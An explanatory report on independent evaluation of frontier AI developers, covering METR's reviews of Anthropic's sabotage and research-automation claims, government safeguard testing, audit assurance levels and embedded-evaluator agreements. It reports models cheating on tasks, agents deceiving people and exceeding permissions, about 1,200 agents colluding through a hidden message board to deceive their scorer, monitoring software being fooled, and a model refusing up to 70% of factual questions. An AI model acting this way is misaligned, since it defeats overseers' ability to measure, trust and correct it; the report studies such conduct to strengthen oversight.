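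In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed mainly with its argument for that conclusion. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide bad intentions on complicated tasks, partly because it would have to plan the deception in its written reasoning, where people and monitoring software could see it. METR replied that some deception might be simple enough for a model to do by habit, without writing anything down. A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way and behave well in them, which would weaken the behavioural tests that Anthropic's argument relied on. METR also criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models.

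An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic dealt with some of the problems by revising its report and others by explaining itself to the reviewers.

One of METR's follow-up questions led to the most important correction. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would wrongly reassure people who read its reasoning. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but nobody had corrected it before METR asked, even though Anthropic's internal reviewers had already drafted their own review.

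The review still relied heavily on Anthropic's good faith. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. To detect misrepresentation, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before publication. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies.

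METR repeated the exercise in February 2026 for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, this time in about three weeks. Anthropic again claimed the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but with more reservations. The reviewers marked themselves "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

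METR had some evidence of its own for this doubt. It had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had changed its equipment between the two tests and searched for cheating differently. If Anthropic's assessment had missed minor misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against frequent misbehaviour or a dramatic jump in ability, but they provide almost no evidence about rare disasters.

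During the review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic thought the true score was probably lower than it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at this, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic then revised its report, which let METR remove 2 significant and 6 minor problems. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly all of the tool's use.

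### A true claim with poor evidence

METR came closest to rejecting a developer's argument in its next review. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. Anthropic reported that none believed it could.

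METR reviewed this argument between 6 March and 27 April. Five of the 16 employees had first given a different answer, with three saying the replacement was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant problem and told readers to rely on the version of its review that reports it.

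According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most sceptical answer the survey offered was that the replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have produced the same headline result as sixteen who thought it was 1%, and a 40% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option below 1%. The survey's title and some of its wording also hinted at the answer the company expected.

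METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could be dangerous without full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. A verdict of "true" alone would have hidden most of what METR learned, since Anthropic's survey could produce the same reassuring result for a later model that was dangerous. Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, when METR published its review on 8 May, and neither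 the claim nor the review covered it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't use it, although METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

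SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has piloted a similar review of an Anthropic Risk Report. SecureBio describes an arrangement in which a reviewer sees the non-public data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion. This is also a confirmatory check, and it suits subjects where publishing the evidence could help someone build a weapon. Such reviews aren't yet routine. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the expertise needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon, although outsiders had studied the model for other dangers.

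### Four companies at once

METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May.

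METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down, though it expected this limit to weaken within months. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete difficult tasks, but that METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of them doing something egregious to gain long-term power.

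METR used an independent method to test Anthropic's monitoring of its AI models. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside the company, an early example of the access that embedded-evaluator agreements formalised later in the year. The researcher played a badly behaved AI and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it could also have read the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

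The companies could decide which of their secrets appeared in the report but had no right to approve the report itself, which was an improvement on the veto in the Anthropic reviews. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to correct or add information.

Even so, the companies had a lot of influence. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and readers would never have known it had taken part. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering points that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusion. Those choices are understandable, but comparisons are among the things outsiders most need from a checker.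 METR's summary of its findings doesn't mention any changes the companies made as a result.

### Flaws that governments and competitors found

The British and American government institutes have the clearest record of finding faults that developers then fixed. They mostly tested claims about safeguards by attacking the safeguards, which makes these independent-method checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both described some of the results in September 2025, after about a year of working with the institutes.

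The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute examined the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining its filters.

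Anthropic gave both institutes access to its filters at several stages of development. It said that one of the attacks they found led it to restructure its safeguards, because a quick fix would have left a weakness in the design. The outside testers therefore seem to have changed the safeguards themselves, which goes further than correcting the company's description of them. However, the evidence for all of this comes mainly from the companies, which chose which findings to describe.

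In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. They wanted to see how the models behaved under tests that their makers had not designed, rather than to check a particular claim by the other company.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's general models, were more willing than Anthropic's to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong. Counting only wrong answers or only refusals would have missed part of this difference.

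The companies didn't claim that these were exact comparisons, since each knew its own models and tests much better than the other's. It is also hard to name a fix that resulted. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results appeared and said the new model improved on several of the weaknesses, but the company had presumably been working on those already. A competitor is also an unusual checker because it has skills and computing power that nonprofits lack. It gains from a rival's failure but has to consider what the rival may publish in return.

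### When the answer ran from 11 hours to more than 270

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own tasks before the model's release. Forkast reported that METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated before. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

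| How the cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length, completing 6 honestly, cheating on 8 and failing 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the 8 attempts are left out. The scoring choice therefore determines whether the model falls below, above or exactly at the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon. METR's real estimate uses tasks of many lengths, and changing how cheating is scored on the longer tasks can multiply the estimated time horizon.

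A model that cheats has not done the job, so it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure, but 11.3 hours is too low if the model could have done the job honestly. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

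METR published all three figures with its reasons for distrusting them, and said that none was a robust measurement of what the model could do. This limited what everyone else could claim. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that, on the standard method, Sol looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos. A developer that wanted to play down the danger could have quoted that figure alone, and someone who wanted to advertise the model or frighten the public could have quoted the 270 hours.

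METR's independent measurement failed, so its overall view of Sol's capabilities had to rest on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. METR was open about this. OpenAI could not have fixed the problem quickly, because METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident tested a developer's account of what had already gone wrong. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

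*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and made a sustained effort to deceive the system that was scoring them. OpenAI's report could explain how the agents got out and what they reached. The investigators concentrated on why the agents acted as they did. They studied the agents' written reasoning to learn whether they understood that people would object, how they thought about helping each other and how they justified deception. This was a new finding as much as a check, and it matters for prevention. A company that thought its agents had got out by accident through a security gap would fix the gap, but might not change the training that had taught them to pursue a high score.

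Six days was a short time for this work. Even if all three investigators were there every day, each had to cover about 67 agents a day. They relied heavily on AI systems to read and sort the records. One investigator, in an account that The Code reposted, said the team had no strong reason to believe that these systems would try to sabotage the investigation. That is reasonable, but it is weaker than having checked, and an AI can also misread another AI's reasoning without meaning to. The investigator thought the team understood the agents' reasoning fairly well overall, and expected this kind of work to become harder.

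OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July, so earlier signs of the same behaviour might have been left out. METR states in the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, decides the scope of its own investigations and has the legal power to demand records.

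The attack had ended more than six weeks before the investigators published, so they did not stop it. METR has since asked developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which would take much longer than six days.

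### How much of this would have happened anyway?

These checks look productive when listed together:

| What the check covered | Checker and time | Result | What the developer changed | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage claim, 2025 | METR, ten weeks | Agreed, with 3 significant problems | Corrected an answer and revised its report | Confirmatory |
| Sabotage claim for Opus 4.6 | METR, three weeks | Agreed, but uncertain about one supporting claim | Revised its report | Mostly confirmatory |
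| Research automation by Opus 4.6 | METR, seven weeks | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected a correction | Mostly confirmatory |
| Rogue deployments at four developers | METR, one-month window | Small ones plausible, robust ones not | None named | Independent method and new findings |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | British and American institutes, about a year | Previously unknown flaws | Fixed flaws and redesigned some safeguards | Independent method |
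| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Each other, early summer 2025 | Different weaknesses | None clearly due to the check | Independent method |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | METR, before release | No reliable figure | None named | Independent method |
| The Hugging Face incident | METR and Redwood, six days | An account of the agents' reasoning | The attack was already over | New findings |

This list can't show a donor what difference the checks made, because outsiders mostly hear about checks that the developer was willing to have and to see published. Anthropic could have vetoed two of the reviews, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn from METR's joint assessment unnoticed. A developer has much more reason to publicise a flaw it has already fixed, which makes both sides look competent, than a flaw it can't fix or an evaluation it ended early. Published cases therefore probably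 overstate how often checks lead to successful fixes, and may understate how many serious problems checkers find.

The developer might also have found the fault itself. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows that companies do find and disclose embarrassing faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted eleven months. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists others from the report, including agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources and training that put considerable pressure on the model's written reasoning. The last is the same kind of problem that came to light a year earlier through a question from METR, so correcting a report evidently doesn't guarantee that the practice behind it will stop.

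Anthropic found the filter gap without an outside checker, which suggests that a donor's money would have been wasted on looking for it, but the company took eleven months. If the chats were spread evenly over that time and an outsider had found the gap after three months, about 97 million of the 133 million would have passed through working filters. The gap was probably open while METR was reviewing the research section of the February Risk Report, but METR had no reason to notice it, because the agreed scope of its review left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

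The benefit of finding a fault depends on how much sooner the checker finds it. Suppose an outside body finds 12 faults before a model's release, and the developer would have found 9 of them a month after release and the other 3 after a year. The check has then prevented 9 × 1 + 3 × 12 = 45 months of exposure. Assuming that all 12 faults would have lasted a year would give 144 months. Four fifths of the benefit comes from the 3 faults that the developer would have been slow to find, and the total of 12 doesn't show which ones those were.

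Counting the faults reviewers find can also understate the value of a check. A company that expects outside review may test more carefully and report more honestly, leaving fewer faults to find. METR's questions had some of this effect, because Anthropic discovered the pressure on its model's reasoning only when it had to give details. Nobody knows how many mistakes the company corrected before METR saw the first draft.

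Better records could settle much of this. They would need to include:

- every check that a developer and a checker agree to start, registered before the work begins, so that abandoned checks stay visible;
- the date on which each side first found each fault, in separate logs that neither side can read until both have finished;
- a rating of how serious each fault was, by people who don't know who found it;
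- for a sample of the checker's faults, how long an in-house team that hasn't heard about them takes to find them in an unrepaired copy of the system.

The last item is the most expensive, because the company has to pay people to look for faults it already knows about, but it is the only one that directly measures what would have happened without the check. Suppose the checker was first to find 15 faults, and the team that wasn't told about them finds 11 within two months. The other 4 are the best estimate of what the check added beyond a short head start. If the raters think those 4 are trivial, the money would have been better spent elsewhere, but a single serious one could justify the whole program.

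Developers could also plant known faults and count how many the in-house and outside testers each find, which would show which ones both miss. To measure the effect of expecting a check, they could choose at random which safeguards outsiders will test, announce the choice in advance, and compare how many faults the in-house teams leave in each group. There are only a few leading developers, but each has many safeguards and releases several models a year, so the sample would grow fairly quickly.

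The Decoder reports that METR has compiled 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, such as defying users, escaping from a test or making up results. If METR's proposal for systematic tracking goes ahead, recording who discovered each incident and how long it had been going on would take very little extra work.

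## Can a check create trust that is not deserved?

A check helps outsiders only if it leaves them believing roughly what the evidence supports. It can also raise their trust beyond that, because they rarely know how hard the checker looked or what the developer held back. Brundage and colleagues describe the aim as "well-calibrated trust". For example, if a person's trust is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims they are 90% sure of turn out to be true.

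In the invented example from earlier, an independent checker confirmed 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and its approval raised an outsider's confidence from 70% to 92%. Now suppose a weaker checker, which reads only the documents the developer gives it, confirms 98% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 700 of them true, it confirms 686 true ones and 270 false ones, so its approval should raise confidence only to 72%. If both checkers label their reports "independently assessed", readers may treat the weak check like the strong one. They would expect about 80 of the 956 confirmed claims to be false, when 270 are.

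Even a very good check can't raise trust in everything it examines. The stronger checker confirms 725 of the 1,000 claims and rejects 275, of which only 35 are true. Confidence in a rejected claim should therefore fall to about 13%, while average confidence across all 1,000 stays at 70%. If trust rises in every company that checkers visit, either the companies improved, people trusted them too little to begin with, or readers are misunderstanding the reports.

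### How labels change trust

In a survey of a representative sample of 302 people, a certification label increased participants' trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*). The 12 people interviewed for the same study thought a label could ease worries about privacy but would do less to settle whether the system worked well.

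The study measured trust, not whether it was justified. An effect on trust that grows with the stakes is useful if the label is reliable, but an unreliable label will mislead people most where mistakes do the most harm.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and sites with something to hide had more reason to want it. A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal was a weak sign that a site was trustworthy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle the case.

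Readers can respond to the strength of a check if someone tells them about it. *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) describes an experiment in which readers had more confidence in a company's sustainability report when the outside assurance was of the stronger of two recognised kinds and came from a leading accounting firm. The firm's name therefore seems to matter as well as its work. There seems to be no similar experiment on checks of the leading AI developers, so nobody knows whether the public would distinguish a six-day investigation from an eleven-week one.

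### What financial auditors call the expectations gap

Financial auditors have long dealt with misplaced trust. The "expectations gap", a term Carl Liggio introduced in 1974, is the difference between what the public thinks an audit does and what auditors actually do. Auditors test samples of transactions. They offer "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that a company's accounts contain no error or fraud large enough to affect a reader's decisions. They don't promise that the company is well run or will survive the year, though many readers believe a clean audit means both.

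Brenda Porter (1993) surveyed opinion in New Zealand on the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they do. About half of the gap came from duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that auditing standards didn't require. Another 34% came from unreasonable expectations, and the remaining 16% from auditors who seemed to be doing their existing duties badly. Explaining audits better to the public would fix only the unreasonable expectations, while the rest needed stricter standards or better auditors.

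When a company fails after its accounts were approved, its auditors have an interest in blaming the public for misunderstanding what an audit does. The accounting firm KPMG approved the accounts of Carillion, a large British construction company, in early 2017, and Carillion collapsed in January 2018. KPMG could have called this a case of the expectations gap, since approved accounts don't guarantee that a company will avoid bankruptcy, but the British accounting regulator later fined the firm £21 million for failures in its audits of Carillion.

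The gap is probably wider in AI, because there are no settled standards for what an evaluator must do. METR agreed, with several reservations, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low sabotage risk. That finding covered one model and one kind of danger, but a reader who sees only "outside evaluator agrees with Anthropic" may conclude that the model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute has tried to prevent this misreading by saying that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

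### Who should have to prove what?

Campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, argue that outside evaluation does more harm than good. Leading researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The campaigners think that, given this disagreement, a company should have to prove its work is safe before continuing. Evaluation instead lets the company continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, and it leaves that task to charities and public bodies, which know much less about the model than the company does.

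The campaigners also say that no company has ever had to withhold a model because of an outside evaluation, and that the money and talent would have been better spent on getting laws passed. Evaluators depend on developers for access and often hire from them, so the campaigners think they look more independent than they are. When evaluators don't mention extinction, the public may assume there is nothing to worry about.

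Defenders of evaluation reply that a law requiring checks is easier to pass when competent checkers already exist. They also point out that in many countries the burden of proof falls on those who want a new rule, whether or not evaluators exist. The United States began requiring evidence of drugs' safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and evidence of their effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. Defenders hope that evaluators can make it easier to adopt similar rules for AI before a disaster happens.

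The defenders have the stronger argument about laws, since even a ban would need people who could tell which systems it covered. But the campaigners are right that the published checks have led developers to make fixes and corrections, not to abandon models. If the risk is as high as the campaigners think, correcting faults one at a time is inadequate, however well it works.

The hardest criticism for evaluators to answer is that good news can mislead people even when it is reported honestly. Some readers who hear that this year's model can't help anyone build a weapon will stop worrying about next year's. An evaluator that held back good news for this reason would soon lose its credibility, so the best it can do is say how long it expects the finding to hold. METR did this in its May report on rogue deployments.

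METR has also published unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

### Tests as permission slips

Another criticism comes from people who worry about too much regulation. In *Certified Uncertain*, written for the Committee for Justice, a conservative American legal group, Depp argues that no finite set of tests can show how a changing AI system will behave with every prompt, user and tool. Depp considers testing and independent investigation essential for finding problems and guiding continual correction, but thinks a licence based on a test would give people confidence that the test can't support.

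*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument in more detail. Regulators trust crash tests because engineers have a theory that connects test results to real crashes. A car that protects its passengers at one speed will also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so good behaviour on a thousand test questions doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the next one.

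Evaluators accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues want periodic audits combined with automatic monitoring, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. A check on a vague claim can easily create undeserved trust, because almost any result is consistent with the claim.

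However, Depp's argument applies much more strongly to passes than to failures. If a model helps a tester break into a protected computer, no theory is needed to conclude that it can. A regulator could therefore block models that fail without certifying those that pass. If tests only guide correction, the developer still decides whether to correct anything, which is the problem outside checking was supposed to address.

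### Saying how much a check proves

Brundage and colleagues try to close the expectations gap with AI Assurance Levels, which grade each audit by how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company says | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
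| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Some of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks in general | Fewer statements, though serious deception is still possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with methods that would expose serious deception | Only matters too small to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

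The difference between the levels matters most if a company is lying. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it monitors all the work its AI agents do inside the company. An auditor at a low level might accept this claim and test whether the monitoring software works. At a higher level, the auditor would look for agents that the software doesn't cover. At the top level, the auditor would also need a way to find out whether the company had hidden some of its computers.

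Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to pay for the tools that the upper two levels still lack, and they want the leading developers to run early trials.

The scale could also mislead people, because it grades the check and not the company. A developer could do badly in an AAL-2 audit while a competitor does well in an AAL-1 audit, yet the higher number would probably sound better in an advertisement. Readers also have to trust the auditor at every level, so Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

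### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's largest assessment of a single company shows how much readers may have to trust the checker. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the staff would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

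Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Its earlier report on four developers had come with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers could therefore judge most of METR's reasoning in that report, but readers of the November report mostly had to decide whether to trust METR.

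Anthropic has a serious argument for secrecy. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster, making the risks worse.

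Other experts' opinions would have been especially useful in this case. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR's team also had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Readers lose little by relying on a competent person's summary when the evidence is clear, but the verdict depends more on who examined the evidence when it is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

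Many people did rely on the report. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that it led many readers to expect faster AI progress. He found their surprise odd, since people inside the companies had been saying similar things for some time. Those readers may have discounted the companies' statements as marketing and trusted METR more because it had nothing to sell. They were probably right to give METR more weight, but they couldn't check whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report, mentions calls for at least the US Congress to see the complete version. Congress could then review METR's judgement without the secrets being published.

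Access to the private evidence showed that Anthropic's public statement gave readers more certainty than the company had. In the published version of its August report, Anthropic described a large speed-up in research thanks to AI, but one that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two times, and it said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two times. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. But readers couldn't have known how uncertain the company was without someone who had read both versions.

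### Anthropic's three tiers

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic announced in October 2026 work under newer terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic presents the alternative to publishing everything relevant to safety as giving outsiders deep access and letting them share evidence and conclusions.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

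- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, is in this tier.
- The middle tier gives evaluators more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- In the top tier, evaluators have roughly the access of an employee and similar publication rights to the middle tier. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

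Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

Readers can infer less from a set of published reports when the developer can veto publication than when it can only redact. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews and find a serious fault in 20, and the developer blocks half of the bad reports. The public sees 90 reports, 10 of them bad, and concludes that serious faults turn up in 11% of reviews instead of 20%. If the developer could only redact, the public would see all 20 bad verdicts, with some of the evidence missing. A favourable report from the lowest tier should therefore carry less weight than one from the upper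 tiers, even if the evaluators are equally good.

Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. This suggests the terms depend on bargaining, so an evaluator that developers need less than they need METR may not get the same terms.

### OpenAI's pilot and the pledge behind it

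On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. The table compares the main terms of six of the arrangements made that autumn.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Scope | Limits on what readers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
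| METR's research-speed assessment at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Six staff, from October | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review, under way in October | One chapter of a Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
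| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developer | Redactions can cover evidence; staff conversations need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase, with a second under discussion | One large training run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

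The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is closer to in-house testing than to a check, so it shouldn't count as a fourth independent opinion on OpenAI's claims.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

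This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it could also keep out the testimony that is hardest to get any other way. An employee's account may be the only evidence that a manager ignored a warning. Refusals are therefore worth looking for in Apollo's reports, and several on one subject would be informative.

Zvi says the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, and the assessors don't have access to OpenAI's internal Slack and can't freely choose whom to talk to. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Zvi finds plausible, but didn't mention the September promise.

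Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, which they said would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there, despite Altman's public commitment. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, so they aren't neutral, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access next year. It may still keep the pledge, but for now a report from the pilot can only support conclusions about the questions OpenAI agreed to.

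### Measuring both against the evaluators' own conditions

The open letter that more than 100 researchers signed on 18 September gives a standard for comparing the two developers. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several evaluators with different expertise, publication with only limited redactions, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee.

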